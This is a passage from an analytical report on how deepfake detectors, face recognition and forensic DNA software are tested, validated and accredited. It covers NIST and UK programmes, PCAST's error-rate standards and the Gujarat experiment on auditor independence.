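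The advertising ban prevents accurate claims as well as misleading ones, so a school will hear about the results only if somebody there reads NIST's report. An alternative would be to let vendors quote their results as long as they also give the number of entries and the worst result for any generator.

Having to supply software that runs offline may also discourage some vendors. Many commercial detectors are online services that their developers update frequently, so a vendor that enters must freeze a version and package it for NIST's servers.

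The challenge is running late. The plan scheduled a rehearsal for May and June 2026 and the two test phases for July to October. In late October, the programme's website still listed the rehearsal submissions as coming soon and gave October as the launch date. NIST described the text challenge and another on image watermarks as ongoing, though it had not yet published the plan for the watermark challenge. It still listed the image and audio challenges, which would matter most to buyers of deepfake detectors, as upcoming.

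A separate NIST project covers deepfakes in forensic work, but it has no published dates or results. According to NIST's *GenAI* page on the project, researchers start with AI-generated faces of people who don't exist, then swap faces or bodies and alter the files to fool detectors while keeping them realistic to people. This avoids making deepfakes of real people without their consent. But if the unaltered faces are also AI-generated, NIST would need to add camera photographs to measure how often a detector flags genuine images as fake.

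According to the same page, the project is needed because current detectors lose 45 to 50 percent of their performance outside academic tests. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues reported nearly the same figures, but their results apply only to free detectors.

The US Department of Homeland Security also tests remote identity checks, in which people prove who they are online. It is extending these tests to cover deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents, according to Kimery (2026) in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*.

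### Guardians of Forensic Evidence

NIST's project for forensic examiners began as a plan for another public contest. *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* (Guan, Zhang and Horan, 2024), a set of conference slides, described an open evaluation that NIST would repeat regularly. Developers would submit detectors, and NIST would publish performance reports, a leaderboard and year-to-year comparisons.

The slides include a small demonstration of why examiners need such tests. The researchers trained two detectors on fakes from older image generators, then tested them on fakes from both older and newer ones. Only one detector performed well on fakes from generators it hadn't been trained on. An examiner who had tested both only on older fakes might have had no reason to prefer it.

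By 2026 the emphasis had changed. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* page, last updated on 17 August, still mentions running evaluations with participants. But the work that it describes in detail is about training forensic examiners to test the tools themselves. NIST plans to publish guidelines and a Deepfake Challenge Kit, which it describes as a hands-on sample "rather than a rigid, final test". The kit has three parts:

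- a sample dataset of authentic and manipulated media, which examiners can use as a pattern for building their own test sets
- scoring software that calculates ROC curves and AUCs
- a technical framework that covers the whole process, from defining the question to writing a report that can withstand scrutiny in court

The guidelines would have examiners collect "dirty" evidence, such as low-quality surveillance footage and clips that social media sites have compressed. Examiners would test tools on older and newer kinds of fakes, and retest the tools after each software update.

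There is a good case for laboratories testing their own tools, because an examiner can test the version the laboratory owns on the kind of files it receives. A national ranking based on clean portraits could easily put the wrong product first for an agency that mostly sees blurry doorbell videos. Rankings also go out of date quickly, as the Podonos tables showed, whereas a laboratory can repeat its test on the day of an update. An examiner who has watched a tool fail will probably also explain its limits better in court than one who has only read its score.

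The main difficulty is getting enough files. A laboratory that tests 100 genuine videos and gets no false alarms can rule out a false positive rate above about 3 percent, but even 3 percent is far too high for many uses. A stricter limit requires thousands of videos of known origin, and few police laboratories have them or the staff time to collect them. If 50 laboratories each run a small test and keep the results to themselves, none of them will learn what they could have learned from one large test. NIST could make the kit much more useful by collecting and combining their results.

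An outside test also avoids a conflict of interest. A laboratory that has already bought a tool and used it in cases has a reason to hope the tool does well, because a poor result could raise questions about old convictions.

NIST favours ROC curves and AUCs because they don't depend on a threshold, but an examiner needs a threshold to decide whether a particular video is fake. The kit would be more useful if examiners had to report the error rates at the threshold they use in casework.

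A public ranking would still be better for buyers with no examiners, such as schools and most procurement offices. They cannot run a validation study however good the instructions are, but they can look up a product's name. Using both probably makes sense for a forensic laboratory. A large official test can rule out weak products, and a small local one can check that the chosen tool works on the laboratory's own files. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the White House's AI Action Plan asked the agency to consider developing a formal guideline and an accompanying voluntary benchmark. NIST has so far explained the guideline in much more detail than the benchmark.

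NIST also promised a request for information, a public notice asking examiners what tools they use, what evidence they receive and how they work. The notice does not seem to have appeared. In August NIST was still saying that it would add a link once the notice was published. The whole approach depends on test files that resemble real casework, and the examiners' answers were supposed to show what that casework looks like.

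### The UK's deepfake detection framework

The British government announced a similar ambition on 5 February 2026 in *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*. It said it would work with Microsoft, other technology companies and academics on a "world-first deepfake detection evaluation framework". It plans to test leading detectors against problems such as sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation, to show the police where the gaps are, and then to use the framework to set expectations for industry.

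It is not entirely clear how far the work had got. The announcement said the government was "set to develop" the framework. Two weeks later, the UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* said the Home Office and its partners, including the Alan Turing Institute, had already launched it. The results would set new standards for industry "once complete".

The announcement came a week after the four-day Deepfake Detection Challenge, which the government funded and Microsoft hosted in London. Officials counted more than 350 participants, including Interpol and members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, though the Home Office unit that helped organise the event counted over 450. Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on* reports that 16 teams worked through five scenarios, such as identifying victims and protecting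 elections. The organisers released a new set of files for each scenario at different times.

Fresh files are a strength because nobody could have trained a detector on them. But an event like this measures people and tools working together under time pressure, so a good analyst could make up for a poor detector. Entry was also voluntary. techUK's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* asked developers to register if they had a tool that worked "with accuracy, speed, and reliability", which was unlikely to attract vendors who doubted their product.

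An earlier challenge, held in 2024, let participants train on about two million real and synthetic files and drew 17 submissions, according to Biometric Update's *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new Deepfake Detection Challenge*. Several, including ones from the University of Southampton and the speech-analysis company Oxford Wave, went on to benchmark testing and user trials. This kind of challenge helps the government find promising tools, but it doesn't help a local police force compare the products that salespeople offer it.

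Microsoft makes generative AI and, according to Iyer and colleagues, also develops deepfake detection. The government has said that Microsoft hosted the event and is collaborating on the framework, but not whether it helps choose the test files or sees them in advance. If it does either, a later test of a Microsoft detector would not be blind. NIST has a similar problem, since the Guardians team obtained recent fakes from Deep Media AI, a company that sells deepfake detection. Testers would find it hard to avoid such companies altogether, because the companies have the newest material and much of the expertise. Testers can still say publicly who supplied what, and leave out a supplier's own files when they score its product.

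The most prominent sceptic has been Ilia Kolochenko, head of the cybersecurity company ImmuniWeb. In The Register's *UK's 'world-first' deepfake detection framework unlikely to stop the fakes, says expert* (2026), he argues that plenty of detection tools already exist and that the bigger question is what to do once a fake is found. He says reputable websites will remove it even without scientific proof, while anonymous ones may not remove it at all. He wants binding laws instead of codes of practice. His argument is a reasonable objection to the claim that the framework will protect the public from deepfakes, but a much weaker objection to testing detectors, because a police force that wants to buy one will struggle to choose among many untested tools.

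The Register also asked the Home Office for a timetable and got no reply. Since then, the main related publication has been *Deepfake detection technology* (2026), a study of the British market that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) released in March. DSIT commissioned the study in late 2024, long before announcing the framework, so it does not contain the framework's results. *Deepfake detection technology* calls the market "nascent", and a summary in CEPIC's *Deepfake Detection in the UK* (2026) adds that the tools are inconsistent and often much less accurate in real use than in controlled tests. The government does not appear to have published scores for any named detector.

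### The face recognition algorithm in Britain's police database

At the Home Office's request, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, has tested the face recognition algorithm that police were already using in the Police National Database. Officers use it to compare a picture of an unknown person, such as a security camera image, with about 19 million custody photographs. NPL tested the algorithm in the police's own system, so there was no question of whether a vendor had submitted a better version than it sold.

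The results became public in December 2025. NPL measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a possible match. The Guardian reported these rates at one of the lower thresholds:

| Person in the picture | Searches that wrongly returned a match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

A single overall figure would have hidden most of this. Suppose police run 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database, 8,000 of them for white people, 1,000 for Asian people and 1,000 for Black people. The overall false positive rate would be about 1 percent, but about 95 of the 98 false matches would involve Asian or Black people.

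Police leaders had known about the problem for over a year. According to documents obtained by The Guardian and Liberty Investigates, they learned in September 2024 that NPL had found the system more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent.

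The forces' complaint had some merit, because many of the lost leads were probably correct. NPL's false positive rate was below 10 percent even for Black women, so if its rates hold for everyday police searches, false matches of this kind can explain only a small part of the 42-point drop. The share of wrong leads could be higher, though, because everyday searches often use worse pictures than a laboratory would. The benefit of the lower threshold was spread across all investigations, but the extra risk of becoming a suspect by mistake fell mainly on Asian people and Black women, who had no say in the decision.

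A better algorithm can reduce both kinds of error at once, and the Home Office said it had bought one. It said independent testing had found settings at which the new algorithm showed no statistically significant bias, and that it would run its own operational tests in early 2026. It also pointed out that trained staff check every possible match before anyone acts on it. This is a useful safeguard, but the staff see only faces the software has already picked out as similar. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council both refused to tell The Guardian which threshold the old system was using in the meantime.

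## What forensic accreditation checks and what it does not

Forensic accreditation examines the laboratory that uses a piece of software, whereas a test by NIST or NPL measures the software itself. Most forensic accreditation is based on ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, including those that analyse drinking water and those that compare bullets. An accredited laboratory has a schedule listing the work that an accreditation body has found it competent to do, and each entry covers specific methods at a specific site.

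A laboratory's accreditation for extracting data from phones does not cover a deepfake detector it buys. The laboratory could later add deepfake detection to its schedule of accreditation, but that entry would cover only how the laboratory uses the product. The vendor still could not truthfully call the product "ISO 17025 accredited", and another laboratory using the same product would need its own entry.

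### What an assessor looks at

Assessors visit the laboratory, usually with an expert in the field, to watch people work and read records, including case notes and reports. They check that staff are trained for their tasks, that the equipment is maintained, and that the laboratory can account for each exhibit from arrival to return. They also review how the laboratory responded to past mistakes.

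These checks deal with real risks. Good software doesn't help, for example, if an examiner loads the wrong video. PCAST, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, noted in a 2016 report on forensic science that human error, such as mixing up samples, is much more likely than two people happening to share a DNA profile.

The standard also requires a laboratory to show that its methods are fit for purpose. But the laboratory largely defines that purpose and decides how well the methods must perform. An assessor can challenge a low target or a weak study, but does not normally repeat the tests.

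US laboratories that do DNA work for the national database also undergo audits against the FBI's Quality Assurance Standards. *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a NIST review by Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024), reports that the auditor answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to validation questions, such as whether the laboratory has carried out accuracy studies and mixture studies. It adds that the audit has no way to judge how reliable the method turned out to be, and that outside assessors typically review each validation study only once.

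A note in ISO/IEC 17025 could mislead laboratories that buy AI tools, because it lets them treat off-the-shelf software in general use as sufficiently validated within the range it was designed for. The note belongs to a clause about managing laboratory data, where it makes sense for software such as spreadsheets. A laboratory that applied it to a deepfake detector would be accepting the vendor's error rates without checking them.

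### Two validations, and what an update does to them

The developer should show that a method can work, and the laboratory should validate it with its own staff, equipment and cases. Suppose a police video unit wants to run a detector on clips that witnesses send through messaging apps. The vendor may have tested thousands of videos, but it doesn't know whether the unit's software recompresses clips on arrival, or how dark and shaky the clips usually are.

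The unit should decide what error rates it can accept before it sees any results. If it will tolerate a false positive rate of 2 percent, the rule of 3 means it needs about 150 genuine clips without a false alarm. It then has to write the limits it finds into its procedure, for example by excluding clips under five seconds. DNA laboratories similarly decline to interpret samples that contain DNA from more than three or four people.

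Local conditions can greatly affect the results of DNA software. One study that Butler and colleagues discuss ran a single program on results from a rapid DNA machine and from standard laboratory equipment. For nine of 30 samples, the two answers differed by a factor of at least ten billion. When three laboratories ran identical files through the same program with matching case assumptions and population data, over 92 percent of the results were within a factor of ten of each other. The software was fairly consistent given the same input, so a developer's tests on its own equipment would have missed much of the variation.

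A software update can undermine both validations. The developer's published error rates apply to the old version, and the laboratory's limits may not suit the new one. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to assess how a change affects a validated method, and to validate the method again if the change affects the earlier validation results.

Retraining a detector's neural network can shift the score of every file, so a laboratory may not be able to confine its checks to the part that changed, as it sometimes can with conventional software. A sensible minimum is to keep a fixed set of files with known answers, run the detector on them before and after each update, and examine every file whose verdict changes. If the detector is an online service, the vendor may update it without telling anyone, so the laboratory would have to rerun the set regularly to find out.

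### Proficiency tests

Accredited laboratories must also compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can, usually through proficiency tests. In a typical DNA test from Collaborative Testing Services, a US provider, the laboratory receives two bloodstains from known people and two stains of unknown origin. It works out whether either person's DNA is in the unknown stains, and the provider marks its answer against the participants' consensus.

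A test provider can reasonably treat the consensus among laboratories as the correct answer when the test is easy. But most laboratories could make the same mistake on a hard test, and the provider would then mark the minority that answered correctly as wrong.

Participants generally do very well. An early draft of NIST's review reported 18 false positives and 80 false negatives among 110,408 possible responses. But the mixtures in these tests are usually easy, with equal volumes of body fluid from two people and plenty of DNA. One of the few harder tests used a mixture of four people's DNA in which some genetic markers had failed to show up. Participants' estimates of the number of people ranged from three to five, and their likelihood ratios ranged from 100 to 10²⁸. Seven results wrongly pointed away from someone whose DNA was in the mixture.

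An examiner's pass on a deepfake proficiency test would need the same scrutiny. Passing a test made up of a few clean clips from a well-known generator would show that the examiner can follow the procedure, but it would provide little evidence of how often the procedure gives the wrong answer on compressed clips from an unfamiliar generator.

### PCAST and the demand for error rates

PCAST's main complaint in 2016 was that forensic scientists had often relied on experience and professional standards where they needed measured error rates. It concluded that neither accreditation nor proficiency testing "can substitute for actual evidence of foundational validity and reliability".

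A method has foundational validity if tests by more than one group have measured how repeatable, reproducible and accurate its results are and found them good enough for the intended use. Validity as applied means that the examiner in a particular case can use the method reliably and actually did so. Accreditation mostly concerns validity as applied, so a laboratory can follow its procedure exactly and keep complete records while using a method that nobody has shown to work.

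For methods that depend on human judgment, PCAST wanted black-box studies, in which researchers give many examiners samples whose source only the researchers know, and count the wrong answers without trying to follow the examiners' reasoning. By this standard, PCAST found good evidence for fingerprint comparison and for analysis of DNA from one person or a simple mixture. It found no studies supporting the use of bitemarks to identify people, prints to identify individual shoes, or microscopes to identify hairs.

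Many studies had tested firearms examiners, but most had a serious design flaw. In the worst designs, the gun that fired each questioned bullet or cartridge case was always among the options, so an examiner could find it by elimination. According to PCAST (2017), an addendum to the original report, such studies understated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by a factor of more than 100. PCAST found only one properly designed firearms study and wanted at least one more before it would call the method valid.

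That study came from Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre, in 2014. Each of 218 examiners received 15 sets of cartridge cases and had to decide whether a questioned case came from the same gun as three known ones.

| True source | Same gun, said examiner | Inconclusive | Different gun, said examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun (1,090 comparisons) | 1,075 | 11 | 4 |
| Different guns (2,178 comparisons) | 22 | 735 | 1,421 |

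The false positive rate depends on how one counts the 735 inconclusive answers. If they stay in the total but don't count as errors, the rate is 22 out of 2,178, or 1.0 percent. PCAST left them out and divided by the 1,443 conclusive answers, which gives 1.5 percent. If they all count as errors, because the right answer was "different gun", the error rate is 35 percent.

Critics of the lowest figure point out that examiners in a study can avoid mistakes by answering "inconclusive" whenever a comparison is difficult, even if they would give a definite answer in a real case. Defenders reply that an examiner who declines to decide has made no false claim, and that forcing a verdict from a poor sample would be worse. Some laboratories also forbid examiners to rule out a gun of the same model based on fine marks alone. Swofford and colleagues (2024), several of them from NIST, proposed a compromise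 in which an inconclusive answer is neither correct nor incorrect, but can be appropriate or inappropriate under the laboratory's procedure.

The compromise is sensible for judging an examiner, but a court also needs to know what an "inconclusive" result implies about the gun. In the Ames study, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 34 percent of comparisons involving different guns and 1 percent of those involving the same gun. An inconclusive result was therefore fairly strong evidence that the guns were different, although a juror would probably take it as neutral. Publishing all six counts lets readers see this.

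### Objections to PCAST, and its replies

On the day the report came out, the US Justice Department said the report had overlooked "numerous published research studies" that seemed to meet PCAST's criteria. PCAST asked for them and received responses from 26 parties, who cited more than 400 papers. It found that it had already reviewed the vast majority. In late December the department told PCAST it had no additional studies to suggest.

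Many forensic organisations argued that a method can be valid without such tests. Some compared their work to medicine, where doctors often act on experience. PCAST answered that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, while the rules of evidence require an expert witness to use reliable methods. According to PCAST, none of these organisations offered another way to show that a method based on judgment is valid.

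A committee of hair and fibre specialists argued that an unknown error rate did not make hair comparison less scientific. PCAST replied that the missing error rate was the central issue, and cited an FBI study in which DNA tests contradicted 11 percent of the hair matches that examiners had made in real cases. That figure is alarming, although it is the share of matches that were wrong, not a false positive rate.

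Fingerprint specialists had a better objection. They feared that demanding only black-box studies would use up the money for research into why examiners make mistakes and into objective methods that depend less on judgment. PCAST largely agreed, at least for methods that had already passed the basic test, such as fingerprint comparison.

The argument continued after PCAST's addendum. The blog Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law (2016) lists published replies, including a 2018 article in which the Justice Department's Ted Hunt responds to PCAST's use of "foundational validity" and its views on error rates. In 2021 the department formally rejected the claim that only black-box studies of PCAST's kind can establish error rates. An average from such a study doesn't give the chance of error in a particular case, which may be much easier or harder than the test samples. This is a reason to test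 a wider range of samples, but it hardly supports testimony without any error rate.

### The precedent of DNA mixture software

Software that interprets mixed DNA is probably the closest precedent for AI detectors in forensic laboratories. A swab from a door handle may contain DNA from several people, and an analyst often cannot tell which genetic markers belong to whom. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele compare two explanations, for example that the suspect contributed to the mixture or that an unknown person did, and report a likelihood ratio.

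In 2016 PCAST accepted the evidence for such programs broadly only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. STRmix's developers responded with *Internal validation of STRmix™* (Bright, Richards and colleagues, 2018), which compiled results on 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories. The FBI published its own validation on 277 mixtures of two to five people. John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, says in the press release *FBI Validates STRmix™ for use on up to Five-Person Mixtures* that the FBI's work "largely meets" PCAST's requirements.

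The 31-laboratory study is more relevant to casework than a test on a developer's own samples would be, because the mixtures came from the laboratories' own validation work. However, it is less independent than its size suggests, because the first five authors all worked at ESR, the New Zealand institute that helped create STRmix, and 28 of the 31 laboratories were already using the program in real cases.

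NIST then reviewed the whole field, publishing a draft in 2021 and, after receiving 63 sets of comments, the final version in December 2024. Butler and colleagues call this type of software the best available tool for interpreting mixtures if a laboratory has validated it on known samples about as complex as those in its cases. They examined 72 published articles and validation summaries from 20 laboratories, and concluded that the public data were not detailed enough for an outsider to assess how reliable the practice is. Many summaries showed graphs without the underlying results, and some omitted the number of samples tested.

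Several laboratories replied that accreditation assessors had already seen their studies, and invited NIST to inspect the studies privately. NIST declined because private inspection would only replace trust in the laboratory with trust in NIST's reviewers. The same argument applies when vendors show a confidential test report to selected customers.

The developers had several answers. Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, had already argued in 2020 that peer review ensures independent assessment. This is only partly convincing, since reviewers cannot check results that are missing from the manuscript. Kalafut (2022) presented an eight-laboratory study of STRmix, with 115 mixtures and more than 61 million likelihood ratios, as a "direct response" to NIST. A paper that seems to be the published version found that results from different laboratories were essentially identical once a person had contributed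 about 100 to 150 trillionths of a gram of DNA. Butler and colleagues observe that the paper does not address whether laboratories should therefore stop using the software on smaller amounts.

NIST had set out to assess how reliable mixture interpretation is in general, but decided after the comments that this was impossible even with better public data. A likelihood ratio depends on the model and the assumptions, so there is no true value to compare it with. Researchers can check whether it favors the correct hypothesis, and whether large values are as rarely misleading as they should be. But Buckleton and colleagues estimate that checking a likelihood ratio of a billion directly would take over a billion tests on people who did not contribute to the mixture.

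One practical check is to run two DNA analysis programs on the same samples and compare the results. A 2024 study did this with STRmix and TrueAllele, using 48 mock crime samples to make 152 comparisons. The two programs' results were within a factor of 100 of each other in 52 percent of comparisons and at least 10,000 times apart in 26 percent. The researchers judged that only 9 percent of the differences would have affected the conclusion about whether someone's DNA was present. But in the worst case, both programs accepted a sample and one of them was badly wrong about it, since TrueAllele favoured the person's absence by at least ten million to one while STRmix favoured their presence by at least a million to one.

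Openness has also led to specific corrections. NIST scientists compared STRmix with EuroForMix, a free program, and published the results for all 428 mixtures. When STRmix's developers criticised particular settings, the NIST team could point to the data in reply. Another comparison of the same two programs uncovered a coding error in EuroForMix. An assessor who only checked that a laboratory had performed a mixture study would probably have missed it.

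### The Regulator's code in England and Wales

England and Wales have a legal framework for such checks. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), which took effect on 2 October 2025, is the second version of a code that the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 requires. Digital Forensics Magazine (2025) describes the code as a baseline for accreditation, validation, competence, impartiality and disclosure, among other things.

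Since 2017, before the code became law, the Regulator has expected digital forensics laboratories that extract data from phones and computers to hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation. The Regulator's validation process starts from what investigators and courts need to know. The laboratory then assesses the risks of error, sets acceptance criteria, tests the method and reports its limits. If it adopts a method that someone else has validated, it must still review that evidence and show that the method works in its own laboratory.

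The code regulates defined activities, so it has no list of approved detectors. A laboratory that uses AI in an activity the code covers has to validate the method as it would any other. In a set of slides, *Using AI in forensic science*, the Regulator (Pugh, 2024) asked "Can AI in forensic science be validated?" and also asked whether practitioners are still in control when software supplies part of their opinion.

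Version 2 of the code also removed the compliance requirement for some activities that still need a suitable regulatory model, according to an explanatory memorandum from the UK government (2025). A police unit that wants to use a deepfake detector therefore has to check which activity its work falls under and whether the code's requirements currently apply to that activity.

Evidence that breaches the code isn't automatically excluded from court. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator's Code* tells prosecutors not to reject evidence merely because it fails to comply. They should consider each case separately, and the question will often be how much weight the evidence deserves. This is reasonable when the breach is a missing signature, but more worrying when the validation study is missing, because then nobody has a sound basis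 for deciding the weight.

The United States has no equivalent national regulator. In slides from about mid-2025, NIST listed standards and guidelines for AI in forensic laboratories among the work it planned to support.

### INTERPOL's seven questions

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, has published a guideline on deepfakes and other manipulated media that includes seven questions for police forces to ask about a new detection tool:

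1. Has anyone other than the developer tested it?
2. Does it work on degraded, compressed or deliberately altered files?
3. Can someone explain its results?
4. Does it give consistent results for different users and systems?
5. Does it fit into existing procedures for handling evidence?
6. Is there a process for updating and re-validating it as generators change?
7. Who is accountable for keeping "snake oil" out?

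These are good questions, especially the sixth, but none asks for a false positive rate or the number of files in the test. A vendor could give reassuring answers to all seven without providing either figure. The guideline also includes a disclaimer that its contents are options for consideration, not recommendations, so an assessor cannot enforce them.

INTERPOL is most sceptical about detectors whose workings nobody can inspect. It calls their percentage scores a "probabilistic guess" and mistakenly contrasts them with DNA analysis, where it says a match needs at least 95 percent confidence to be defensible in court. DNA laboratories typically report likelihood ratios and have no general 95 percent rule, and Butler and colleagues found that different laboratories can reach very different answers on the same DNA mixture.

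PCAST's approach suggests that a detector can be validated without being explainable. Nobody can inspect a firearms examiner's reasoning directly, so researchers count the examiner's errors. A tool that shows its workings can still mislead people, like one of the mapping tools that Rettinger and colleagues tested. But an explanation is useful in a particular case, because it may reveal that the detector reacted to a caption or a video filter.

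For now, INTERPOL sees AI detectors mainly as a way to produce leads, which a trained examiner then checks by other methods. This is sensible, but a wrong lead can do harm. If a detector labels a genuine abuse video as synthetic, officers may stop looking for the child before any examiner sees the file. INTERPOL notes that current tools flag some real recordings as fake purely because of their poor quality.

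### Validating a detector when the generators keep changing

Deepfake generators change every few months, so a laboratory can validate a detector on every generator it can obtain and still face an untested one the next month. Some forgers also test their work against detectors before they release it. DNA mixtures are difficult to analyse too, but human DNA does not change in response to the analysis software.

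Even the known conditions produce many combinations to test. Butler and colleagues call all the conditions that could affect a result the "factor space". For a deepfake detector, these might include ten generators, four levels of compression and three resolutions, which makes 120 combinations. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent in each would take about 300 fakes per combination with no misses, or 36,000 in all. A laboratory would have to test the combinations it sees most often and accept wider uncertainty about the rest.

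The false positive rate should stay valid longer than the miss rate because it depends on genuine recordings, and cameras change more slowly than generators. It still needs checking, since new phones increasingly use AI to sharpen and retouch ordinary pictures. Suppose a detector has a well-established false positive rate of 1 percent and catches 95 percent of fakes from familiar generators but only 10 percent from a new one. A flag is then 95 times as likely for a familiar fake as for a genuine file, and still 10 times as likely for a new fake. A clean result is about 20 times as likely for a genuine file as for a familiar fake, but only 1.1 times as likely for a genuine file as for a new fake.

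A laboratory could therefore reasonably give some weight to a flag but not treat a clean result as evidence that a recent file is genuine. This would disappoint many users, since police and courts often want to know whether they can trust a recording.

Laboratories can also measure how well a detector works on fakes from new generators. One way is to train the detector several times, leaving out a different generator each time, and test it on the one left out. Usually only the developer can do this. A laboratory that buys the detector can instead keep one version fixed and test it every three months on fakes from generators released since then. If the catch rate falls from 90 to 70 percent in six months, the laboratory has a rough idea of how often it needs to validate the detector again. The detector could still do much worse on the next generator than the trend suggests.

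Accreditation could accommodate this, because some accreditation bodies already grant a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory change its methods within agreed limits between assessors' visits if it validates each change. For a deepfake detector, the limits could include an expiry date for each validation and a list of the generators it covered. An assessor would then check whether the laboratory had repeated its tests on time and stopped using the detector if it failed. In the practice Butler and colleagues describe, outside assessors typically look at a validation study once, so a laboratory could still be relying on a study from 2024 for a video made this week.

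## Who pays the tester, and who checks the tester

The assessors who visit a forensic laboratory work for an accreditation body, and other accreditation bodies check that body. A vendor that advertises a test by an "internationally recognised accredited laboratory" relies on this whole chain, but only the laboratory runs the detector.

| Who checks | What they examine | Do they measure the detector's errors? |
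|---|---|---|
| Test laboratory | The detector, on a set of files | Yes |
| Accreditation body | The laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records | No, though its assessors may watch a test |
| Peer evaluators | The accreditation body's office, and its assessors at work | No |

Peer reviews of the bodies that accredit laboratories long ran under the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). According to ILAC, the evaluators are generally senior staff from experienced accreditation bodies. They visit the office of the body under review, then observe real assessments to check whether its assessors look closely enough to judge a laboratory's competence. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), which began work on 1 January, has taken over from ILAC and its counterpart for certifiers.

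At the top of the chain, an evaluator may observe an assessor who is observing a laboratory technician. This oversight helps find incompetent laboratories, and it lets a buyer in one country rely on a laboratory in another without visiting it. But all the evidence about the product is in the laboratory's test report, so if the vendor won't show that report, the buyer has only paperwork about the laboratory.

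Even a genuine report may cover very little. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires them to state in their reports that the results relate only to the items tested. If the customer supplied the samples, the laboratory must also state that the results apply to the samples as received. A vendor could therefore give an accredited laboratory 500 easily detected fakes and get back an accurate report of a near-perfect score, without the laboratory or its accreditor doing anything wrong.

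Vendors pay laboratories, and laboratories pay accreditation bodies, so each checker is paid by the party it checks. The EU limits this problem for accreditation bodies by allowing each member state only one national body, which must not make a profit or compete for customers. The United States has several accreditation bodies that compete with each other. Neither the EU nor the United States applies such limits to test laboratories.

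### When the vendor chooses and pays

A laboratory that fails a vendor's detector may lose that vendor's next order, and other vendors may avoid a laboratory known to be strict. The school that relies on the report didn't hire the laboratory and usually doesn't know which other laboratories the vendor considered.

This can matter even if the laboratory doesn't invent results, because it can accept an easier set of files, a narrower question or a gentler summary. IPVM alleges that roughly this happened with the stadium test of Evolv's scanner. Professional pride and the fear of exposure work against these pressures, and it is hard to tell by reasoning alone which are stronger. There is a good experiment on this question, although it concerns factories.

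### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, many polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when doing one properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

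Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for a system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
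- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well their readings matched the repeat measurements.

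Near the end of the study, the researchers sent the engineers to a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect them. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Auditors who made up readings apparently chose ones that were low enough to pass but not suspiciously low.

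Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they also reported more violations at the plants under the new one. So the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up their waste water. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network involved, puts the fall at 28 percent. This result is less certain than the one on false reports because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share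 of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no randomly chosen group went without it. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone repeats a fifth of their readings.

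Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the auditor nor the regulator can influence the match. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August that also call for random assignment. But the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and another clause mentions audits that an auditor takes on "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company under audit. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid. If a company can still choose its auditor for some audits and pay them directly, it would have much the same influence as before.

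### What carries over to detectors

Credentials did not keep the auditors honest, and this is the finding most likely to apply to other kinds of testing. Gujarat's auditors were qualified, regularly recertified and at risk of losing their licences, and accreditation relies mainly on the same safeguards. The same firms behaved differently once clients could no longer choose their auditor and someone might repeat the work. Detector laboratories are unlikely to be completely immune to this, though those with an international reputation to protect are probably more careful than auditors who sold reports for less than the measurements cost.

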